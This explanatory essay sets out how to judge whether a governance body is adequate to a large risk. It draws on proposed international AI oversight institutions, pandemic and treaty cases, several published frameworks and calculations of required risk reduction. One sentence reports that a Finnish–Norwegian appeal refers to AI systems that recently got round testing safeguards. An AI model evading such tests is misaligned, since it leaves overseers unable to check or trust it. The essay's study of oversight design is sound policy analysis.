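# How to judge whether a governance body is adequate to the risk it is meant to manage

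## What it means for a governance body to be adequate to a risk

A governance body is an organisation that studies a risky activity, sets rules for it, supervises it or enforces limits on it. Examples include the World Health Organization, a national aviation regulator and the committee that writes safety standards for lifts. Such a body is adequate to a risk if it can perform the functions that the risk requires, at the level and speed required. For many everyday risks, governments learn whether a body is adequate by seeing where it fails. After a bridge collapses, for example, they give the inspectorate more engineers. A pandemic, a nuclear war or a grave failure of advanced AI would do too much harm for governments to learn this way, so someone has to judge the body beforehand.

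Several proposals made in the autumn of 2026 call for such a judgement. An official advising a government on any of them must say whether a body or framework that does not yet exist could manage the risk. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards. It asks UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Three weeks later around 400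 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a multilateral framework with common approaches to testing and independent oversight, which he wants by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

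### Mandate, authority and resources

A governance body's adequacy depends heavily on the mandate, authority and resources its founders give it. Its mandate is the set of tasks and subjects they formally assign to it. If a town's food inspectors are responsible for restaurants but not market stalls, they can't make the stalls safe, even if they are diligent. Authority is the power to obtain information, make decisions and make others comply. A lifeguard who can order swimmers out of the water has more authority than one who can only advise them to leave. Resources are the money, staff, expertise, equipment and access the body can count on. A fire brigade with one engine for a city of a million people has too few resources, however good its charter is.

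International bodies run into the same limits. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff complains that the UN Security Council's peace and security mandate kept it from discussing the dangers of AI more fully in September 2026. Members also worried about straying into the work of other UN agencies. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which could in principle cover autonomous weapons, lacks authority. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) points out that the treaty has no means of enforcing its decisions.

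The bodies that oversee the chemical and biological weapons treaties differ in both resources and authority. In 2019, the chemical weapons organisation had around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no verification system. Tripling that unit's budget would not give its staff the right to enter a laboratory, since negotiations on a verification regime had failed in the early 2000s. A shortage of resources and a lack of authority call for different remedies, so it makes sense to record them separately.

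A governance body may have access to AI models as a power or only as a favour. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers, among other bodies, a joint research project on AI safety, and warns that it might struggle to get adequate access to the models it wants to study. A company that lets researchers in as a favour can also shut them out, so nobody should count such access as a power, even if it is useful while it lasts.

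### Adequacy, effectiveness, legitimacy and feasibility

A governance body is adequate if it could manage the risk it is responsible for, whether or not it has done so effectively. Judging its effectiveness requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Adequacy also differs from legitimacy, which is whether the people and states subject to the body accept it as rightful, and from feasibility, which is whether states will agree to a proposal.

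Adequacy makes good performance possible but does not guarantee it. A well-staffed food inspectorate with full powers can still fail through bad management. Good outcomes also don't show that a body is adequate. If one inspector covers 2,000 kitchens and the town goes a year without an outbreak, the inspectorate is still inadequate, and careful cooks and luck may explain the result.

Guterres has described the UN as legitimate but not adequate. At the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026, he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. He also said that post-war institutions, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety, show the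 reverse combination. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), which rates possible groupings of countries for writing AI safety standards, scores them high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy.

Feasibility is a separate question. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which shows that it was feasible, but the accord is voluntary and, as Report notes, has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Finnish and Norwegian proposal is more ambitious and further from agreement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 endorsements at launch, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. By the end of October more than 30 political leaders supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026),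 a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that a group of mid-sized economies could work around the missing powers by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and audits. That might give a body some leverage over companies whose home governments had not joined it.

As that suggestion implies, the four properties affect one another. Companies will give fewer honest answers to a body they regard as illegitimate, and this can weaken it as much as a budget cut. There is still a strong case for judging each property separately, because a single overall verdict would hide trade-offs between them. For example, negotiators can often win signatures by taking powers out of a draft, which makes the proposal more feasible but less adequate.

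### The functions a risk may require

Six functions cover most of what a large risk may demand.

- Assess: find out how likely the harm is, how bad it could be and what drives it.
- Warn: tell the people who can act, early enough for them to act.
- Set rules: lay down what is permitted and what precautions are due.
- Verify: check, through reports, audits or inspections, whether people follow the rules.
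- Enforce: stop or penalise those who do not, or keep dangerous materials out of their hands.
- Respond: limit the damage once something has gone wrong.

Lists of this kind differ between authors. Ho and colleagues name eight functions for AI. Building consensus on risks corresponds to assessment, while setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs correspond roughly to rules, verification and enforcement. They add support for countries and firms that are trying to implement standards, which may determine whether a rule has any effect. The other three functions are safety research, building frontier AI and widening access to it. Their list has no separate entry for warning or emergency response. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals into seven models, one of which covers stabilisation and emergency response.

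Adequacy includes the capacity to respond to incidents. According to a UN envoy cited in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, high-income countries have about 500 teams able to intervene in AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A body could write excellent rules and still leave most of the world without a team to call. In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers of foreign AI models to have the ability to cut them off in an emergency, as a condition of the sale.

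A risk does not automatically need all six functions. Asteroids occur naturally, so a body that deals with them has no offenders to inspect or punish. Rhodes and Kemp judge the arrangements for spotting and tracking asteroids to be reasonably good, but find preparation for an impact and response to it weak. The same arrangements would be inadequate for biological weapons, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can often make pathogens too, and someone has to check which it is doing. The list of required functions therefore has to come from the risk. Fisher and Sandberg (2022) complain in *A safe governance space for humanity* that most schemes for global risks instead "begin with a favoured system of governance".

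### Four types of body

Governance bodies fall into four broad types by function. An advisory body assesses and warns but cannot bind anyone. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose motto, quoted in *International AI Institutions*, is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A standard-setting body writes technical specifications, usually by consensus and for voluntary use, as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does for thousands of products. A supervisory body obtains information and checks conduct, as chemical weapons inspectors do. An enforcing body can impose consequences, such as grounding an aircraft or refusing a licence.

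| Type of body | Assess | Warn | Set rules | Verify | Enforce | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Standard-setting | In part | Rarely | Yes, usually voluntary | Rarely | No | No |
| Supervisory | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Enforcing | Often | Often | Often | Often | Yes | Sometimes |

The table gives the usual pattern, but many real organisations mix the types, and their names are a poor guide to what they do. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed what he called a standards body for frontier AI. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes an organisation funded by the AI companies, with US government backing and a majority-independent board, modelled on the private regulator that polices Wall Street brokers. Its main work would be to test models for dangerous capabilities.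 Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release; later, a model would have to pass before it could enter the US market. On the scheme above, this is a supervisory body that works by consent and may grow into an enforcing one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power from the start to block unsafe models. Both bodies would probably examine much the same models, but at least in the early years, a company could still release a model that did badly in the standards body's tests, whereas the federal agency could block it.

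### How large a risk

A body is adequate only to a risk of a particular size, and there is no agreed measure for the largest risks. Fisher and Sandberg adopt Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They set the threshold at harm to tens of millions of people or costs in the trillions of dollars. Rhodes and Kemp reserve the term for risks that could plausibly kill 10% or more of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* says that no definition is universally accepted and questions whether a precise cut-off is possible or meaningful.

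Whether a body is adequate can depend on which threshold is used. COVID-19 meets Fisher and Sandberg's threshold on cost alone but falls far short of the 10% mark. A health agency that could contain another pandemic of that severity might be adequate at the lower threshold but quite inadequate at the higher one, because many of its staff would be ill or dead and its suppliers shut. Anyone who calls a body adequate should therefore say how bad an event they have in mind.

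### Judging a proposal

Evaluators can judge an existing body by its budgets, staff lists, inspection reports and how it handled past emergencies. Even this evidence is thin for very rare catastrophes, because decades without a disaster may be weak evidence about a body that has never been tested. For a proposed body, evaluators have only the text of the proposal and the comparisons its backers draw.

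The text being assessed may be short. The Finnish and Norwegian call, for example, creates no UN agency, names no thresholds and establishes no mandatory testing regime, according to Hindustan Times. The institution it outlines would clearly set rules, one of the six functions. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing a method for others to use. Convening states might or might not lead to a response, and the call doesn't mention enforcement. At this stage, an assessor can say only that the body could be adequate if the eventual treaty gives it certain powers, and the useful part of the work is listing those powers.

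Comparisons with existing bodies need similar care. Støre likened the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports, but the comparison doesn't settle what the institution would do. Ho and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent for a body that sets standards and may monitor compliance, and they cite its nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for a quite different body that would share advanced technology. *International AI Institutions* warns that analogies with organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how far world politics has changed, since states now tend to extend existing institutions and avoid creating new ones. The writer in IPS Journal is more hopeful, and recalls that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the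 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989, by asking what the new body needed to do. That is the right question to ask, but both organisations began among fairly like-minded governments, which made them easier to start than a body that needs both Washington and Beijing to take part.

"Functional adequacy" is a convenient phrase for what all such judgements assess, but it refers to a family of tests that draw on different evidence, not to a single established test. Some theorists reason from the nature of the risk, as Fisher and Sandberg do when they derive necessary conditions for governing it. Analysts can calculate how reliably a body must perform to reduce the residual risk (the risk that remains after it has done its work) to a tolerable level. Reviewers read charters, treaties and proposals, as Rhodes and Kemp do in their survey. Official inspectors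 and accreditors examine public bodies at work, researchers test statistically whether the features people look for in a body go with better performance, and inquiries reconstruct what went wrong in bodies that failed. Reasoning, calculation and document review can be applied directly to a body that exists only on paper. Inspections, statistics and inquiries need bodies with a history, so their findings apply to a proposed body only as far as it resembles the ones studied.

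## Criteria derived from the nature of global risks

Fisher and Sandberg derive their criteria from how global risks behave. They regard pandemics, climate change, great-power war and most other risks of that scale as complex adaptive networks, which consist of many connected parts that adjust to one another without anyone controlling the whole. In city traffic, for example, drivers react to each other, and one stalled car can jam a whole district in a way nobody could foresee by studying a single car.

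Tom Pegram and Julia Kreienkamp distinguish complex problems, such as managing traffic, from complicated ones, such as repairing a watch. A watch has many parts, but they fit together in fixed ways, so a repairer can trace each fault to its cause. According to Pegram and Kreienkamp, older institutions such as the UN Security Council suit complicated problems, where fixed rules can keep order, but are much less suited to complex ones.

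Fisher and Sandberg use the term reflexivity to mean that whatever a governing body does changes the system, and the changed system then affects the body in turn. This made governments part of the network they were trying to govern during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some authorities were overconfident early on, and people later took this as evidence that those authorities knew little. Many then resisted masks and vaccines, infections rose, governments imposed stricter rules, and the rules provoked demonstrations.

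Some global risks fit the description of a complex network better than others. Fisher and Sandberg look for the features of such a network in 18 risks. For asteroid impacts they record neither connectivity nor distributed control, and much of the complexity they do find is in how people respond to the disaster. Conditions that follow from complexity therefore apply less strongly to a body that tracks asteroids than to one that handles pandemics. AI is probably more like pandemics than asteroid impacts. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes feedback loops that arise when developers train models on machine-generated data, and links between AI systems and critical infrastructure.

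### Five necessary conditions

Fisher and Sandberg derive five conditions for governing such risks. They claim that a body must meet all five to govern these risks effectively, but they accept that the list may be incomplete and that a body could meet every condition and still fail.

The people who run the body must recognise that they cannot fully predict or control the risk. This is hard because people want certainty and politicians gain by claiming more control than they have. Fisher and Sandberg take their account of the usual mistake from the political scientist James Scott. Officials fail to understand a confusing reality, blame it for being irrational and then impose a tidy plan of their own. An assessor could look for this fault by checking whether the body's charter has a procedure for correcting mistaken forecasts. If it has none, its drafters probably assumed that the forecasts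 would be right.

A governance body must be flexible and fast because a complex network can change suddenly and irreversibly, with little warning. Rigid structures may do well for a time, but flexible ones are better able to survive such changes. Automated systems make the problem worse because they can make decisions in seconds, too fast for supervisors to follow, especially a committee that meets four times a year.

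Integrated monitoring and action means that a body both watches the main features of the risk and can act on what it sees. Health workers can bring an epidemic under control if they can trace and isolate every contact of infected people, but a list of contacts is of little use if the agency cannot isolate anyone. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks before they collapse, which serves as a warning, but others collapse without one. Fisher and Sandberg also warn about Goodhart's law, the principle that an indicator loses its value as information once it becomes a target. For example, if a ministry judges its inspectors by the number of visits they make, they will make many short visits.

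Cooperation and coordination are necessary because a body can rarely monitor a global risk or respond to it quickly without them. However, the least enthusiastic party tends to set the limit on what a group does together, which political scientists call the law of the least ambitious programme. Fisher and Sandberg say little about how to overcome this obstacle.

Their last condition is resilience and preparedness, since some disasters will happen whatever a governance body does. Urban farms and local power supplies are less vulnerable to a single failure than fully centralised systems. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research organisation, has considered stockpiles, low-light greenhouses and microbial protein as ways to feed people if volcanic dust blocked the sun. Persuading governments to invest in such measures beforehand may be "the most difficult problem of all".

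### Ashby's law and the rice farmers

The demand for flexibility rests partly on the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Variety means the number of states a system can be in, or the number of responses a controller can make. Suppose a health agency faces *D* kinds of outbreak and has *R* possible responses, and that no two kinds of outbreak end the same way under the same response. However well the agency chooses, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain possible. With 12 kinds of outbreak and three responses, that is at least four outcomes. To guarantee the outcome it wants, the agency needs 12 responses. Fisher and Sandberg state the law a little more strongly, saying that a controller needs more potential variety than the system it governs.

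Taken literally, the requirement that a governance body have as many responses as the world has ways of going wrong would make adequate global governance impossible, because no agency has that many. Fisher and Sandberg cite an objection from Peters and colleagues, who argue that simple rules can be enough. Balinese rice farmers have followed the rule "copy your most successful neighbours" and have survived centuries of political upheaval and war. Fisher and Sandberg therefore suggest that a body might concentrate on a few decision points where it can change things quickly.

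The farmers' example does not transfer easily to global catastrophes. The farmers had many neighbours who tried different things, and they learned what to avoid from one another's poor harvests. Together, the farms arguably already had the variety that Ashby's law requires. If a risk strikes everyone at once, nobody has a successful neighbour to copy. The example supports letting countries try different policies against smaller risks better than it supports a simple rule against the largest ones.

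### Fourteen proposals, few organisations

Fisher and Sandberg rated 14 published proposals against their conditions and found that three met all five. The first, from supply chain research, is to balance central control against the parts' freedom to organise themselves. The second is to write policies that can adapt when experts disagree about the models or the probabilities. In the third, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, planners estimate when each measure will stop working, map the alternatives and set triggers for switching between them. Two others came close: resilience thinking, which aims to keep a system within safe limits as it changes, and sensitive intervention points, where feedback amplifies a small push. Fisher and Sandberg consider adaptive policies the most promising approach. They know of no existing governance system that meets all five conditions.

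These ratings are of little help in judging organisations, because all five leading entries are ways of making decisions, which a ministry, a treaty secretariat or a charity could adopt. Two entries that do concern how institutions are arranged, one on dispersed authority and one on orchestrating interactions between institutions, earned only one mark each. Fisher and Sandberg also did the rating themselves, and their judgements are not entirely consistent. They mark sensitive intervention points as meeting the recognition and resilience criteria, but explain elsewhere in the paper that the method does not strictly require either.

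The conditions do not include a mandate, legal power or money, although preparedness costs money. A research institute with a modest outlook, excellent data and a quick-moving staff could do well on much of the list without the power to close a laboratory. The conditions are also hard to use for comparing bodies, and a government still has to decide which ones deserve more money even if all of them fail.

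Adriana Abdenur argued in a 2020 report for the Global Challenges Foundation that strengthening the existing system is the most effective and legitimate way to deal with poorly understood risks. Fisher and Sandberg reply that this is "ill-conceived in principle and dangerous in practice", because governments built the existing institutions for complicated problems, not complex ones.

The history of disease reporting partly supports both sides. The economist Scott Barrett recounts it in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. They had no legal duty to report it, because the International Health Regulations covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments then revised the regulations, which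 Barrett considers much improved. This was the kind of repair that Abdenur recommends. But it came after the outbreak, and Barrett thought the revised rules still did not secure enough capacity to detect new diseases. Fisher and Sandberg's objection is strongest where waiting to learn from a first failure would be too dangerous. But they do not show that governments could agree on a new system any sooner than they could repair the old one.

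### A prize for a better design

In November 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation launched the New Shape Prize, a $5 million contest that invited the public to design models of global cooperation that could handle the greatest threats to humanity. Evanoff reports in *Rise of the Prize* that it drew 2,702 entries from 122 countries. AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017* reproduces the rules, which set out seven assessment criteria.

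- Core values: the good of all humankind and the equal value of all people must guide decisions.
- Decision-making capacity: crippling delays must not prevent decisions.
- Effectiveness: the model must include means to ensure that people carry decisions out.
- Resources and financing: it must have enough people and materials, with equitable funding.
- General security: it must protect nations and ethnic groups from attack, help them settle internal disputes fairly and stop conflicts from turning into wars.
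- Flexibility: it must allow changes to its own structure.
- Accountability and transparency: outsiders must be able to see how it takes decisions, hold decision-makers responsible and overturn acts that exceed its mandate.

Entrants had to define each component's functions, area of responsibility and extent of decision-making power, although mandate was not a separate criterion. Unlike Fisher and Sandberg's conditions, the criteria cover money and the power to carry out decisions, so a think tank could not meet them.

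The organisers expected the criteria to conflict. A veto for every state, for example, guards against abuse of power but can cause crippling delays. The organisers did not weight the criteria, but said that how entrants handled such trade-offs would be an important factor in judging. Entrants also had to show that major states would accept their model in the foreseeable future. This requirement mixed feasibility with adequacy, so a weak design that the United States and China liked could beat a strong one that they would reject.

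The New Shape Prize judges finished their work in 2018, and the foundation prepared to present the top proposals at the Paris Peace Forum that November. Evanoff doubts that such a contest can reliably find the best ideas, because even excellent judges will make mistakes about unfamiliar and untested schemes. He contrasts it with the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The XPRIZE judges could watch the craft fly, but the New Shape Prize judges had only an essay and the entrant's argument, up to 2,750 words long, that the model met the criteria.

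Robert Whitfield, chair of the trustees of the One World Trust, praised the foundation's question but thought its list of risks was too short. The list covered climate change and other environmental damage, political violence including weapons of mass destruction, extreme poverty and rapid population growth. He thought it neglected existential risks, which threaten all future generations, and the new dangers emerging in this century. This matters for judging adequacy because designers fit their models to the threats they are given. A model could satisfy all seven criteria for war and climate change but have no means of detecting an engineered virus. The foundation has since widened its interests. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has chapters on near-Earth asteroids and on AI in military decision-making, though not on AI in general.

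### A powerful body with bad aims

A capable body can be dangerous if it pursues the wrong goals. In *Key characteristics for evaluating future global governance institutions*, Gil (2021) makes this danger central to a test with five characteristics. The test applies to what he calls global agents, which include world governments, international institutions, dominant states and powerful companies, and he judges them by their effect on the long-term future. He wrote the post as an intern project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

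Benevolence is how well an agent's values fit the aim of improving that future. Competence is its ability to make good plans, which depends on its information, expertise, internal coordination and staff incentives. Power covers the other means of carrying out plans, such as wealth, political influence and physical force. Stability is the likelihood that the agent will keep its values and capabilities. Scope is how much of civilisation the agent controls, and how fully.

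The New Shape criteria also require good values and safeguards against abuse, but they treat each quality as a separate requirement. In Gil's framework, the value of one characteristic depends on another. More power makes a benevolent and competent body better but a badly motivated one worse. A scoring rule that added up marks would wrongly rank a strong body with bad aims above a weak one with the same aims. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is a familiar example. Giving a captured regulator the sole right to license a technology may do more harm than leaving it weak.

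Gil's discussion of stability also complicates the demand for flexibility. He warns against giving more power to an agent, even a benevolent one, if a change of leadership could easily change its values. A governance body may therefore need rules that let it change its methods quickly but make its purposes hard to change. This distinction is missing from the New Shape call and from Fisher and Sandberg's conditions.

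Benevolence is the hardest of the five to assess. Gil suggests looking at founding documents and the values of key decision-makers, but admits that an organisation's stated values may differ from its real ones and that an institution may not behave as a single agent. He also acknowledges that, under his definition, a world government that treated people poorly for a time could count as somewhat benevolent if its existence reduced the risk of extinction. Few governments deciding whether to create a body would accept that use of the word, so assessors would do better to check for specific safeguards, such as independent appointments, limits on emergency powers and courts that can overrule the body.

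### One country, most countries or every country

The authority a body needs also depends on how many countries have to act. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett studies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it has paid for them, so each country is tempted to let others pay. Barrett's chapter titles divide these goods into "single best efforts", "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links".

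**Asteroid defence** needs only a single best effort. The 2007 *Resources* commentary *Why we need to focus on global public goods* imagines an asteroid that will strike in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. One capable country could deflect it, and would have every reason to do so alone. Barrett's chapter compares the cost of the project, *C*, with the benefit to the country that gains most, *B*₁. If *B*₁ is greater than *C*, that country would gain by paying for the whole project. If *C* is greater than *B*₁ but smaller than the combined benefits to all countries, the project is worth doing but no country will do it alone.

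To manage the risk of an asteroid that threatens everyone, a body needs to be able to detect it, raise the alarm and coordinate the response, but it needs hardly any power to compel states. If a smaller asteroid were heading for a poor country, the countries with rockets might not gain enough to act. Barrett describes a similar problem in medicine, where only 10% of global research funds in 2000 went to the diseases that made up 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people. In such cases the body needs its own money or an agreed way to share the cost.

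Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but receives only part of the benefit. If only a few countries cut emissions, some of their industry may move elsewhere. A body for this kind of problem needs the power to attract members, check their conduct and penalise countries that stay out or cheat. The penalty must be severe enough to change behaviour, and other states must be willing to impose it.

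Barrett compares the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries that did not join. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Amendments in 1990 added payments to developing countries for the extra cost of complying. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalties. The United States stayed out, and by the end of 2007 Canada, which had joined, was exceeding its limit by more than 30%.

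Design was only part of the difference. Anomaly (2009) points out in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, that the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap and effective substitutes, while cleaner energy was much more expensive. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal cuts would have brought the United States benefits 65 times their cost even if it had acted alone. A treaty needs to do less to secure compliance when incentives are that strong, so an assessor should be cautious about assuming that Montreal's powers would be sufficient where compliance costs far more.

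Negotiators can sometimes change the task so that a body needs less authority. Early rules against oil pollution limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but inspectors could hardly check this. In the 1970s governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had them and turn it away if it did not. As more ports enforced the rule, owners had more reason to comply, and Barrett reports perfect compliance.

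**Disease eradication** succeeds only if the weakest participant does its part. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's example of an island surrounded by dykes, where the lowest dyke determines how safe everyone is. In the same way, one country with smallpox could have reinfected the rest. By Barrett's figures, about $100 million in international assistance for the eradication campaign saved the world some $1.35 billion a year, yet voluntary contributions came slowly and in small amounts.

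Punishment helps little when the weakest participant is poor or at war. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in 1977 in Somalia, which then had a government that could assist the campaign. That government fell in 1991, and the Resources commentary expresses doubt that the world could eradicate smallpox today. A body for this type of problem needs access to every territory, and the money and staff to do the work where the local government cannot. The World Health Organization has a useful legal advantage because its regulations bind all member states except those that explicitly reject them. But it had no authority to intervene in Sudan's civil war, and a lull in the fighting may have made eradication possible.

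One risk can contain more than one of these problems. A single laboratory might discover a better way to make AI systems safe and share it with everyone, but preventing the release of a dangerous model could depend on the least careful developer able to build one. A research body might be adequate for making such a discovery but have no authority over releases.

Barrett's scheme works best where everyone agrees that the outcome is good. Anomaly criticises him for extending it to human rights and to bans on genetic enhancement, where people disagree about what is desirable. The same caution applies to any body whose prospective members disagree about whether the danger is real. Its founders would have to persuade them that the effort is worth contributing to before working out how to make them contribute.

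### Criteria that recur

The four approaches overlap, but this is only weak evidence that the shared criteria are right. The approaches are not fully independent, since Fisher published his reflections on the New Shape competition in 2019, before his paper with Sandberg appeared. Agreement among theorists also cannot show that bodies with these features perform better, which has to be tested statistically on real organisations. The table separates the requirements each author states from those that appear only indirectly or under certain conditions.

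| Criterion | Fisher and Sandberg | New Shape Prize | Gil | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined mandate | No | In the entry rules, not the criteria | No | No |
| Power to carry out or enforce decisions | In part, as acting on information | Yes | Yes | Mainly for total-effort problems |
| Money and staff | Only as investment in preparedness | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially where some countries cannot pay |
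| Fast decisions | Yes | Yes | In part, under competence | No |
| Capacity to change | Yes | Yes | For methods more than values | No |
| Good information about the risk | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
| Participation by states | Yes | Acceptance by major states | In part, under scope | One, most or all, depending on the problem |
| Good aims | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguards against abuse | No | Yes | In part, as checks and balances | No |
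| Preparation for failure | Yes | No | No | No |

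## Calculating how well a body must perform

Criteria such as speed, money and legal power do not show how much of each a body needs. An assessor can get a rough idea by working out how much of the risk the body has to remove. Let *p* be the chance in any year that a catastrophe happens without the body, *L* the number of deaths it would cause, and *T* the number of deaths a year that society will tolerate from this source. The expected loss is *pL* deaths a year. If the body removes a share *e* of that loss, by making the catastrophe rarer or less deadly, the residual risk is *pL*(1 − *e*). This must be no larger than *T*, so:

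*e* ≥ 1 − *T*/(*pL*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year. If society will tolerate 100 deaths a year, the body must remove at least 99% of the risk. If the same event would kill only 100,000 people, the expected loss is already at the tolerable level of 100 deaths a year, so the formula requires no reduction.

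A body that removes 90% of the larger risk still leaves 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, it must cut the risk tenfold again, for a total reduction of 99%. The Open University advises people who communicate risk to explain this scale, on which each tenfold cut removes 90% of the remaining risk.

*p* should already reflect other precautions, such as companies' own safeguards, or the assessor will credit the body with risk reduction that those precautions provide. The formula also gives the same weight to 10 million deaths once in a thousand years and 10,000 deaths every year. Many people would consider the single disaster worse because a society may not recover from it, so they would want a lower *T*.

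### Four steps in a chain

To prevent a disaster, a body usually has to detect the danger, decide what to do, act in time and secure compliance. If each step works 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all four work only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the example, that leaves some 3,400 expected deaths a year. To reach 99% overall, each step has to work about 99.75% of the time, or fail only once in 400 attempts.

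Averaging the scores for each step can make an ineffective body look adequate. A body with perfect detection, decisions and timing but no means of securing compliance averages 75%, yet it prevents nothing. A chain of steps can never do better than its weakest step, so that step is usually the best place to spend money. Raising a step from 50% to 60% raises the chain's overall success rate by a fifth, while raising another from 90% to 100% raises it by only a ninth.

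In practice, the steps are rarely independent. Political pressure that delays a warning may also weaken enforcement. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 90% of the time when all four fail on the same occasions, but only 60% when no two ever do. It cannot reach 99%, so an assessor can reject a body that needs 99% without knowing how its failures are linked. A more exact figure requires estimating how often each step succeeds when the earlier ones have, such as how often the body decides well once it has detected a danger.

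Two independent bodies that each stop 90% of disasters will together stop 99%. If each body must instead complete four steps, each 90% reliable, two bodies working separately will together stop about 88%. If either can take over from the other at any step, each step becomes 99% reliable and the pair stops about 96%. This favours agencies that share warnings and can act on each other's decisions.

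Bodies that share information can fail together. If two regulators rely on the same company's data, and the danger doesn't show up in that data in 5% of cases, the pair cannot stop more than 95% of disasters, however good their staff are. A second body also adds little if it repeats a step that already works, such as detection, while neither body can make anyone comply.

### Where the tolerable loss comes from

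Regulators of dangerous industries publish limits that can serve as a starting point for *T*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the limits for British nuclear plants, under which the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

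A risk between the two nuclear limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. According to Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, industry widely takes the boundaries from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. On this approach, a body that meets the upper limit should still reduce the risk further if it can do so cheaply.

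Limits on individual risk work badly for catastrophes. The risk in the example, spread over 8 billion people, gives the average person a 1.25 in a million chance of dying each year, which is barely above the "broadly acceptable" level. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, which accounts for how many people could die at once.

Engineers often state limits on societal risk on a frequency-consequence diagram, or F/N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis gives *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, because larger accidents have to be rarer. On some lines, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. On steeper lines, it must be rarer still, which is one way to express a special aversion to large disasters. Such curves are used for dams as well as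 chemical plants.

HSE has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain were over that limit. The table applies three possible limits to the example, which has 10,000 expected deaths a year.

| Basis for the limit | Tolerable deaths a year | Share the body must remove |
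|---|---|---|
| A risk of 1 in a million a year for each of 8 billion people | 8,000 | 20% |
| The figure assumed in the example | 100 | 99% |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, extended in proportion to 10 million | 0.01 | 99.9999% |

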